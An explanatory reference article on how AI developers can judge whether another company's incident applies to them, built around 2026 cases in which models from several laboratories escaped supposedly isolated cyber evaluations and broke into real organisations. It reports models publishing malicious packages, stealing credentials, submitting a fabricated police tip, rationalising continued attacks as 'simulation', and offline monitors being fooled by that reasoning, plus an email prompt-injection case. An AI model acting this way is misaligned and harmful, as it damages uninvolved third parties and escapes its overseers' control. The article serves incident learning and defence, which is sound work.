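# When another company's AI incident applies to your own systems: shared suppliers, shared components and shared foundation models

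## What AI developers share, and what it means for an incident elsewhere to apply

AI developers depend on many of the same models, software packages and outside firms. A failure at one company may therefore come from something its competitors also use, so competitors that learn of it have reason to check their own systems even if nothing has visibly gone wrong. Airlines and nuclear operators have had organised ways of learning from one another's failures for decades, but AI developers are only starting to build them.

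An external incident report describes a failure or near miss in a system that the reader's own organisation does not run. In an applicability review, an organisation decides whether such a report bears on its own systems and what to do if it does. A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so, and definitions differ on whether it counts. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the definitions of the OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development) and the EU's AI Act are based on harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, also includes near harm. The wider definition is better for judging relevance, because the same fault can injure someone at one company and, by luck, nobody at another.

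### Where developers overlap

The most visible component that AI developers share is the foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build other models or products. A company that builds a product on another company's foundation model is a downstream developer. It often rents the model through an API, an interface that lets its own software send the model requests and receive answers. Many products can run on one model, and a weakness in the model affects all of them unless a product's own software catches it. If a model handles a task well in English but badly in another language, every product built on it starts with the same gap. A single fault in a shared part that produces failures in several organisations is called a common cause.

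Developers can also share training data, meaning the text, images and human ratings a model learns from. Two developers can train quite different models on the same purchased dataset, and both models can pick up the same errors from it. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list ways data contributes to incidents, including deliberate poisoning (planting harmful material in the data), false or unrepresentative content, and private information that the model later repeats. They also include human feedback, because people who reward agreeable answers over correct ones teach a model to flatter.

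Software libraries are packages of ready-written code that a developer installs instead of writing its own. In an AI product, some of them are part of the harness, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and an environment to act in. Ezell and colleagues use the word "scaffolding" for much the same thing when they write about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as a web browser. One of their examples is a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because it never receives all the error messages. If the scaffolding drops those messages, a better model will not fix the problem, and other products with the same scaffolding have it too.

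A shared supplier is a firm that provides software, data, evaluation or infrastructure to more than one AI developer. Data suppliers hire people to write and grade training examples. Evaluation suppliers test models, often before release and often in a simulated environment. Such a firm can expose a customer to an incident even if the customer's product contains none of its components, because it holds confidential material or runs the customer's model on machines the customer does not control. Cloud infrastructure, meaning the rented computers and storage on which models train and run, also comes from suppliers, but is worth treating as a separate layer because so much else depends on it. It also scatters the evidence of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that the signs can lie with partner companies, cloud providers and downstream developers, so nobody sees all of them.

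Methods are the hardest layer to see. Developers learn training recipes and test designs from published papers and from staff who change jobs, so two companies can have the same flaw in their recipes even though no file or contract connects them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI's tentative explanation, according to Ezell and colleagues, was a set of changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. A competitor that trains on its users' approval could have the same problem without using any of OpenAI's code.

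### Four questions

An applicability review can ask four questions. Their order is this reference's own, and it puts the checks that usually take little work before those that usually take more.

1. Do we have the part that failed?
2. Does the condition that made it fail hold here?
3. Has it already happened here unnoticed?
4. Does the other company's fix reach us?

A company can check whether it uses the affected component if it keeps a component inventory, which records the models, libraries, datasets and services a system depends on, with their versions. For software, this is usually called a software bill of materials (SBOM). In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. According to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov, NIST's report on the workshop stresses the need for detailed records of deployed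 models, data sources, agents, infrastructure and third-party dependencies. Participants also wanted contracts to include incident notification clauses and audit rights, because model providers, resellers and cloud firms may hold technical documentation that their customers lack.

An inventory will rarely list methods. The closest thing to such a list is the change log that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep for each new model version, recording the training data, feedback and learning methods used.

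Having the part is not enough, because AI failures depend heavily on circumstances. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, told the NIST workshop that the behaviour of AI systems is tightly bound to deployment context, data and model components, and that causes are hard to work out from what an observer can see. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example from Paeth and colleagues, of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle and similar injuries. One began with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. Someone who runs that vehicle on a private site without stop signs has the part in both cases, but only the braking accident is a warning. (For software, suppliers can publish the answer "present but not affected" as a standard status code.)

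A company that has the part and meets the condition may already have had a similar incident. It can check by running a retrospective search, which looks through stored logs or transcripts for earlier, unnoticed cases of a failure reported elsewhere. Anthropic ran one in 2026 after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence that nothing happened. In a study of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people rather than automated monitors raised 38.3 per cent of incidents.

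The search also depends on logs that still exist. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which the developer stored nothing by default. If a report arrives six weeks after the event, the evidence may well be gone, so a sensible team preserves its logs as soon as a report looks serious, before answering any of the questions.

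A developer can fix a problem in the model, in the harness or in the instructions, and each kind of fix reaches different users. In September 2024 Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the standing instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation) on how to respond to news from after the model's cutoff date. Ezell and colleagues point out that a system prompt comes with the developer's own interface and may be missing when another company uses the model through the API. A downstream developer with the same problem would then have had to write its own line. A company that has downloaded a copy of a model, or that deliberately stays on an old version, also doesn't get later fixes to the model.

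### A worked example

Suppose a company rents model M, installs library L and hires evaluator E, and in one week receives a report about each.

According to the report on L, release 4.2 sent passwords to an outside server. The component inventory shows that the company has only ever installed 4.0, both in its product and on its test machines. The company does not have the part that failed, so the review ends.

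The report on M comes from another downstream developer, whose assistant obeyed instructions hidden in incoming emails and forwarded private messages. The company rents the same version of M, and its product also reads and sends email, so the condition holds. If the product had no access to email, the review could have stopped there. The company searches its logs and finds no earlier case. The report still applies, because the other developer fixed the problem by adding a filter to its own harness and M itself has not changed, so the company has to build its own filter.

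The report on E describes a test environment that had internet access when it should have had none. E ran the same environment, with the same settings, for the company in the spring. E has since closed the gap for all its customers, including the company, but the fix only protects future tests. The search of the spring transcripts turns up two runs in which the company's model contacted outside machines, so the company now has its own incident to deal with.

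### What a usable report contains

All three answers depended on details, such as a release number or where someone had made a repair. Ezell and colleagues sort the information investigators need into activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They say the report should give the exact model and system version, settings that are not sensitive, the identity and version of each tool, what each tool allows the agent to do, and a redacted log. The developer should keep the full logs, change logs and scaffolding code, and hand them over when an investigator requests them. Arranged by the four questions, with the fix added, the contents are roughly as follows.

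| Contents of the report | What a reader elsewhere can do with it |
|---|---|
| Exact model and system version | Look it up in the component inventory |
| Harness, including system prompt, tools and tool versions | Check for the same parts, and see what the model was able to do |
| Configuration, such as permissions and runtime settings | Compare conditions |
| Sequence of events, with inputs, outputs and times | Know what to search for in old logs |
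| Cause, and how certain the reporter is of it | Tell the condition that mattered from those that happened to be present |
| Fix, and where the developer made it | Work out whether it arrives automatically |

Public accounts often fall well short of this. EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed a malicious email with hidden instructions to make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could infer from the public record that the scaffolding had failed to filter inputs and outputs. They could not tell whether the model had misclassified the hidden commands as a user's request or had classified them correctly and followed them anyway. They write that judging whether the fix was adequate would take more data, including change logs for Copilot's defences. Another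 developer would want to know which of the two failures occurred, because they may well need different fixes.

Sidhu and colleagues propose a report template with fields for much of this, including model version, level of autonomy, connected tools, dates and suspected causes. They also want reporters to mark whether each entry is known, estimated or unknown. If the stated cause is a guess, a reader at another company cannot safely close their review just because that cause is absent from their own systems.

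### The limits of public incident databases

Several public databases collect reports of AI incidents. Two of them, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, take their cases largely from news articles. Ezell and colleagues find that the records lack activity logs, system details and information about tools, which make up most of the table above. The databases are useful for identifying trends, such as which sectors and kinds of harm recur, but they describe causes only coarsely. For example, one entry lists "distributional bias" as the reason a Korean chatbot made offensive remarks about minorities. A developer deciding whether its own system has the same problem would want more specific information, such as whether the instructions to human raters had skewed the feedback.

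Standardising incident reports may help only somewhat. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, presented at the NIST workshop, describes the working draft of an international standard for the contents of AI incident reports, with a target date of October 2027. The draft has 36 data elements. Some describe the AI system and the analysis of the incident, but the largest category describes the harm.

Companies know far more about the causes of their incidents than they publish. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, attributes the silence to liability. Plaintiffs may obtain an honest written account of what went wrong through legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents, and use it against the company. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, points to a jury's March 2026 verdict against Meta and Google over social media addiction,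 with roughly two thousand further suits waiting on the outcome. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding liability. This may well make a company's own products safer, but it does little for outsiders who use the same faulty component. McGregor concedes that after eight years the hoped-for network of companies and governments sharing incident data has not formed.

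### Written procedures for outside incidents

No large laboratory appears to have published a written procedure for reviewing other companies' incidents. Sidhu and colleagues examined the public safety frameworks of eleven developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. About half set out a dedicated framework for incident response and investigation, but none of the summaries mentions a review of failures elsewhere. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, recorded that OpenAI described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and on-call staff. It found no information on a serious-incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025 that covers, among other things, how it responds to safety incidents.

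This is fairly weak evidence of absence. Sidhu and colleagues caution that their survey does not reflect all internal practice, and because it asked about monitoring after release, it could have missed a clause on outside incidents.

The closest thing to a written rule is the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI), published in 2025. Companies that sign it agree to reassess their safety frameworks when they have reasonable grounds to think them inadequate. One example is a serious incident or near miss, in their own or "similar models", that likely indicates an unacceptable large-scale risk from one of their models. Signatories also consider incidents in similar models when they list a model's risks, and the code includes incident databases among the possible sources. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the code's safety chapter goes far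 beyond current industry practice.

Even so, these measures let the signatory choose the method of review. The phrase "similar models" also describes some of the overlaps poorly, since an evaluator can test two very different models in the same faulty environment.

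## Anthropic's search of its own records after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's live systems. The models escaped through a zero-day, a previously unknown software flaw. METR, an independent AI testing organisation, and Redwood Research later found that roughly 700 AI agents had taken part in a coordinated swarm, according to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*.

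None of this involved Anthropic or its model, Claude. Anthropic searched its own evaluations anyway, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the dates:

- July 23: the review of transcripts begins. Some of them suggest that Claude may have reached the internet, and Anthropic stops all its cyber evaluations the same day.
- July 24: Anthropic identifies three incidents.
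- July 27: it notifies the three affected organisations and Irregular, the outside firm that built the evaluations and also worked for other laboratories.
- July 30: it publishes its account.

The review covered 141,006 runs, each a single attempt by a model at one exercise. In six of them, Claude had broken into the real systems of outside organisations, three in total. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed anything.

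All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into another machine in a fictional scenario to find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation and had no internet access. It did have access, because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company with the same name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

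### What Anthropic looked for

A security team that reads a disclosure like OpenAI's will probably start by checking whether it runs the same software, installing a patch if there is one, and searching its logs for signs that someone has used the flaw. These steps are worth taking because other companies may well have installed the same component, but they would have found none of Anthropic's six runs. In those runs, Claude got out through an internet connection that neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew was open. It used no unknown flaw, and a patch for OpenAI's problem would not have closed the connection.

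Anthropic searched its records for cases where Claude had been able to reach the internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. It looked for any such failure of isolation, whether or not it happened the same way as in OpenAI's incident, and found three incidents.

In an applicability review, the reviewer first asks whether the company has the part that failed, and the answer therefore depends on how the reviewer defines that part. Many companies can answer no and close the review if the part is a particular piece of software, but every company that runs dangerous tests has the part if it is defined as the isolation of test environments. A reviewer can reach the broader definition by identifying which safeguard the incident got past, then checking whether anything has got past the same safeguard in the company's own systems by any route.

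The question can also be too broad. "Has one of our models ever done something harmful?" would cover every possible incident, but it gives searchers little to look for. Unexpected internet access leaves traces in a transcript, such as the address of a public website, which is probably a large part of why Anthropic could find three incidents in two days.

An easier check is to try to connect to an outside machine from inside each test environment. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet paths before an evaluation among the measures that could have prevented the incidents. But a connection test only shows whether the environment can reach outside machines now, so it cannot replace a search of past records.

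### Six runs in 141,006

Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. Suppose a company with less time had read a random sample of 1,000 runs instead of searching them all. Each of the six bad runs would have had a 0.7 per cent chance of landing in the sample. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.042,

or about 4 per cent. In the other 96 per cent of cases the company would have read a thousand transcripts, found nothing, and perhaps told its board that it had looked into the matter.

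The chance of finding an incident rises slowly with sample size. The company would need to read about 15,400 runs for an even chance of finding at least one of the six, and about 55,400 for a 95 per cent chance. Finding one run would also reveal only one incident. Two of the three incidents consisted of a single run each, so a 95 per cent chance of catching all three would require reading about 137,000 runs, nearly the whole set.

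By a standard rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* runs contains no cases of a problem, the true rate is below about 3 in *n*, with 95 per cent confidence. With a clean sample of 1,000, about 420 of Anthropic's 141,006 runs could still be bad. That may be good enough for a small defect such as a badly formatted answer, but not for a problem where a single case means that a model broke into somebody's database.

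The six runs are also not independent. They come from three scenarios, and four of them come from a single scenario whose fictional company shared its name with a real website, a problem present every time a model attempted that exercise. All three scenarios also depended on the same mistake about internet access. The sampling figures above still hold, because they only concern random draws from a fixed set of runs, but it would be wrong to treat 1 in 23,500 as the rate at which Claude attacks real companies. A developer whose environments really were sealed should expect no cases of this kind, and one that ran the badly named scenario thousands of times might expect many.

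Clustering can also make a search easier. A company can group its runs by environment and supplier and read a few from each group first. Once it finds a bad run, it should read every other run of that scenario, then the supplier's other scenarios.

### What the first search missed

Anthropic's July search missed an incident. In an assessment published on September 9, the company explains that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had left out, from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic scanned the set and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system.

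SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that the model disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's, which made the exercise impossible. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the evaluation kept it from leaving. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports eight attempts to leave. The model then found a route to the internet that a model in one of the earlier incidents had also used, got into an outside system, and read one person's personal information.

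The question Anthropic asked in July fits this case, because Irregular had built this exercise too, with the same kind of open connection. The problem was the choice of transcripts. Anthropic had scanned the runs in which it believed Claude could have obtained internet access, but a false belief about which environments had access had caused the incidents. A company that selects records this way repeats its original mistake in the search. It would be safer to start with all runs of a given type and exclude an environment only after testing its connection.

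After the January case, Anthropic ran a much broader search. It covered roughly 481 million transcripts, including everything from its Frontier Red Team (the staff who probe its models for dangerous abilities), many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, and training records.

| Search | Records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July | 141,006 cyber evaluation runs | Three incidents, in six runs |
| August | The cyber transcripts that the July search had left out | A fourth incident, in one run from January |
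| Reported in September | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four incidents, and no others of similar or worse severity |

The wide search first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. Human review would have been impractical, because one person spending a minute on each transcript would need about 77 working years.

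The wide search found the four known incidents again, which is mildly reassuring. This shows that the method can catch incidents like those, but not that it catches the ones nobody knew about. A harder test would be to hide invented incidents of other kinds among the records and count how many the search finds.

Anthropic tested whether part of its offline monitoring, in which a model reads transcripts after the fact, would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the messages, the actions and their results, it flagged about 50 per cent. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not noticed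 the harm and written about it. A company that uses AI for a retrospective search should probably run the search twice, once with the model's reasoning and once without it.

Anthropic also found some near misses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, its post of August 31, reports that the company ran automated monitors over recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. In evaluations that used its own sandbox tooling (a sandbox is an isolated environment for running software), it found no model that had escaped to reach outside resources it was not supposed to. It did find various configuration mistakes that models had used, though none had led to a compromise of anything outside. A search that counted only harm would have excluded these mistakes, which are the kind that led to the four incidents.

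### How different the two cases were

In July Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing and listed four ways its own incidents differed. It said it had found them in a proactive review, before the affected organisations noticed. Claude had used an open path, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited a new vulnerability. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a harness and operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself does not behave as its developer intends. It also said the most recent of the three models had stopped when it identified its target as real.

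The second difference has held up. It is some evidence about skill, since finding an unknown flaw takes more ability than using an existing connection. But for another company that wants to know whether it is exposed, Anthropic's case is the more worrying of the two, because plenty of organisations could have left a connection open by accident.

Anthropic withdrew most of the third claim in September. It had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning, and now says this did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. In its new assessment, Anthropic blames two habits in the models as well as the open connection. These are biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when that could do harm.

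The evidence for bias in Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic took the outputs the model had seen during the incident and showed them one at a time, without context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies classified 79 per cent of them as signs of a real system. The original model had clearly labelled what it saw as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions during the incident. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged more often that the target might be real, but went ahead about as often as before. It stopped attacking the real package registry only when a line in the output explicitly stated that the machine was live on the public internet.

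The fourth difference looks weaker too. When Anthropic replayed the research model's run from the point where it had backed off, the model backed off again only about 5 or 6 per cent of the time. Anthropic concedes that the original decision may have been luck.

These revisions change what other developers need to check. A developer who read the July account could reasonably have checked only its network settings. Given the September account, it also needs to find out whether its own models would behave like this if they ever got out.

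### Testing whether Claude would do the same

Anthropic ran tests based on OpenAI's incident as well as its own. It built a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, in which a model was given an exercise that it could not complete honestly. The model could reach the answer only by attacking a simulated package manager and then a simulated Hugging Face. Anthropic made the break-ins easy so that the test would measure willingness more than skill. None of the eight Claude models, including Mythos 5, attacked. A variant of Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 38 per cent of runs, but Anthropic had deliberately trained it to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored, which is known as reward hacking.

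The broader simulations gave much worse results. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 82 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. The newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In another set of tasks, unrelated to cybersecurity, a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

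The breadth of the question matters here, as it did for the records. If Anthropic had only asked whether its models would repeat OpenAI's attack, it would have concluded that they would not. The problem with Mythos 5 showed up in tests of what a model does when its task is impossible and the way out is open or easy to force.

The percentages are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because an automated auditor built the scenarios and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. The models also justified their harmful actions by saying that something in the scenario was fake, which was true in a simulation. Anthropic does not know how often such conditions come up in real use. Still, the gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models in the exercise is large, and the actual incident is consistent with it.

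Before the summer, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its scope. It now includes such scenarios in its standard testing before release. Another developer could run similar tests without knowing anything about Irregular's environments or the flaw that OpenAI's models found.

### The incidents disclosed in October

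On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases, which it rated as significantly less severe than the earlier ones, with minimal real-world impact. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts them in four groups. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to get data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

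One incident involved the Philadelphia police. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to one about an unsolved homicide. The model sent in a tip, written as if by a witness, about someone who fitted the suspect's description and had been close to one of the streets that the page named. In fact, the page gave no description of a suspect. Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone.

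The model submitted the tip on July 18, and Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on September 28. The police department's system had marked it as spam, so it never reached the centre that handles live information. The department still called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The other cases were also discovered in late September, according to a White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The worse incidents had gone unnoticed for longer. The earliest of those found in July had happened about three months before, in April, and the one from January went unnoticed for about seven months.

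Haiku sent the tip five days before the July search began, but Anthropic had no reason to expect that search to find it. The search covered cyber evaluations and looked for internet access where there should have been none. Haiku's task involved live web pages from the start, so isolation was not a relevant safeguard. Its instructions ruled out steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but did not mention submitting forms.

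The scan of 481 million transcripts included many evaluations outside cybersecurity, and Anthropic published its result on September 9, nineteen days before it discovered the tip. Either the transcript was not among those scanned or the scan did not flag it. The published result would be accurate in both cases, since it only ruled out further incidents of similar or worse severity. Readers of such a statement need to know how the company judged severity, because a team looking for hacked databases may consider a false tip about a homicide minor, while the police department saw it quite differently.

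Catching cases like this means looking for anything a model did to an outside system that the system's owner or the person who set the task would not have wanted. Such actions are much harder to find than a connection that should not exist. Many web tasks involve submitting a form, so a reviewer has to read the instructions and the page to see that this submission was wrong. Anthropic has partly avoided the problem for the future by extending its cutoff of internet access to all internal evaluations, which removes live websites from them.

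### Sceptical readings of the timing

Anthropic calls its July review proactive, but the press focused more on what preceded it. Fortune (2026) opened its report with the fact that the disclosure came days after OpenAI's, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the break-ins had gone undetected earlier in the year. The implied criticism is that Anthropic had the transcripts all along and looked at them only after a competitor's models had attacked someone.

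That seems right, and Anthropic largely concedes it. It says it began the review in response to OpenAI's incident, and that real-time monitoring or a more thorough reading of its transcripts could have helped find the problem sooner. Calling the review "proactive" is fair only in the narrower sense that no victim had complained. But the sequence is also good evidence that disclosing an incident helps other companies find their own problems. The open connection had been there since January at the latest, and Anthropic found it within three days of reading about OpenAI's incident.

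A more hostile reading is that AI companies use such stories to advertise how powerful their models are. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and the founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, warned in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* that vendors who use these incidents for marketing and fundraising are "playing with fire", because a victim could file a criminal complaint. The July list of differences does make Anthropic look better than OpenAI. But the September assessment is hard to explain as marketing, because in it Anthropic withdrew its most favorable July claim and admitted to a training decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse.

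The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned clients that two laboratories disclosing incidents within nine days did not establish an industry pattern. The short gap is almost no evidence of how often such incidents happen, because the first disclosure caused the second. The incidents were spread over months. If more companies search their records after a public failure, there will be more bursts of disclosures, and their timing will mostly reflect when the companies searched.

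The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* raises the worry that companies have an incentive not to search for incidents, because their duty to report one begins only when they know about it. Anthropic's experience shows that searching can be expensive. The article argues that almost no other developer could run a search on that scale, and even so the January case was not found until August. But cost is a weaker excuse than it seems. The July search was about 3,400 times smaller and found three of the four incidents, and a check for open connections would have cost even less.

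Almost everything known about these searches comes from Anthropic. METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. This access could let METR check what the searches missed and when Anthropic first knew of the incidents. METR published a report on Anthropic on November 5, but it covers the use of AI in the company's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

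## One evaluation supplier, four laboratories: Irregular in 2026

Irregular, which built the exercises in Anthropic's four incidents, had other customers. Meta and Google have both confirmed that their models reached the internet during Irregular's tests and broke into real companies. OpenAI is the fourth laboratory with a case, which it disclosed the day before Meta disclosed its own. That case is separate from the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

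Irregular is a start-up with offices in Israel and the US. Laboratories hire it to measure how well an unreleased model can attack computer systems. For these tests, the laboratories switch off some of the model's usual safeguards, which would hide what it can do. With those safeguards off, the main protection for everybody else is the isolation of the test environment.

### Dates

| Laboratory | When it happened | When the laboratory learned of it | Who found it | When it became public |
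|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April 2026 | July 23–24 | Anthropic, in a search of its transcripts | July 30 |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January 2026 | August | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | September 9 |
| OpenAI | Not published | July 29 | Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | Not published | Late July, going by Irregular's statement | Probably Irregular; Meta has not said | August 5 |
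| Google | May 2026 | Late July | Irregular | September 18, after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

Nobody noticed any of these incidents while they were happening. Anthropic found its own by searching its records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, and it notified Irregular on July 27. OpenAI (2026) reports that two days later, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website. OpenAI therefore learned of this second incident through a competitor and a shared supplier.

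Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, places all the incidents in May, but only Google has given that date. The missing dates for OpenAI and Meta matter to Irregular's other customers, who need to know how long the connection was open to decide which of their old runs to search. In Anthropic's cases, the connection was open in at least one exercise as early as January.

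### One fault or several

Irregular wrote in *Addressing Recent Incidents*, posted on August 14, that the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario" and that the later disclosures were not materially separate incidents. It repeated this in September, when Google's case became public.

The laboratories' own statements describe two faults. All four laboratories report that the internet connection was open although the exercises were meant to be isolated. The second fault was a fictional company name that matched a real web domain. Irregular had used such a name in an exercise where a model had to help a malicious employee get into the company's production database (the live one that the business runs on). OpenAI and Google report a name clash of this kind, as does Anthropic for one of its four incidents. Meta's own words do not show whether a name clash also contributed to its case.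 According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said only that its model had exploited a weakness in another company's service "in a manner similar to previously reported instances".

So the open connection was probably one fault that affected everyone, but it was not confined to one scenario. Anthropic says its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. In one of them, Claude published its malicious package because a document in the exercise contained instructions for staff to install software that did not exist, not because of a clash of company names. In its own post, Irregular concentrates on the scenario with the name clash but concedes that most of the issues it found came from internet access controls.

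In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's wording. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. The distinction affects what other customers would do. A customer that heard about a problem in a single scenario would check whether it had ever run that scenario and close its review if it had not. Anthropic's other incidents show that this could be a mistake, because other exercises had the same open connection.

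Irregular also gave three explanations for the clash: human error, a domain too obscure for its initial check to find, and the general risk that someone registers a matching domain after the exercise is built. Woodward pointed out that these imply different failures and that Irregular did not say which one occurred. Irregular now plans to recheck names before each run. That would catch newly registered domains, but repeating the original check would not help much if it was too shallow.

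The number of victims is also unclear. Irregular writes that different models attacked the same real domain and that the incident involved several of its customers, which suggests that models from competing laboratories broke into the same company. None of the laboratories has named it. OpenAI's model exploited a basic weakness in a website, then operated the site using credentials it had found. Google's model guessed a password. Meta's model changed its victim's internal systems, according to an unnamed source in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. If some of these victims were the same company, each laboratory saw only the damage its own model did.

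Two of Google's three victims did not share the fictional company's name. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, on how Gemini reached them. Gemini searched the web for the fictional name, found public repositories containing other companies' credentials, and used those to get into more systems. Closing the internet connection would have prevented these break-ins, while a better name only might have.

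### Who was supposed to check

Anthropic wrote the instructions for its tests, and Irregular supplied the machines. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, although Anthropic had not configured the machines and neither company had checked the network path before the tests began.

The companies describe the cause in two ways. Anthropic and OpenAI both mention a misconfiguration, which suggests that somebody meant to close the connection and failed. Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding, which suggests that each side had a different idea of what the settings were supposed to be. A source in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) supports the second description, calling the evaluations "typically internet-enabled" and saying that the laboratories and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards.

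If that is right, some exercises may normally have had an open connection, and every customer that assumed otherwise would have had the problem. If the connection was left open by mistake, other exercises may have been properly closed off from the internet. It is unclear from the public statements which is the case. Irregular says that access was available unintentionally, but it also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access because real attackers have it.

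Anthropic also says that none of the prompts in its four incidents specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Irregular says the instructions in the exercise with the name clash did give the target's internal addresses, so the models knew where the target should be, but apparently not that everything else was off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

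That may be too hopeful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had a similar problem in late July with internet access it had deliberately enabled. Its prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and several systems they were not, but did not explain how they were allowed to use the open internet. AISI still found 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5 also often did serious harm outside a stated scope when the exercise had no solution within it.

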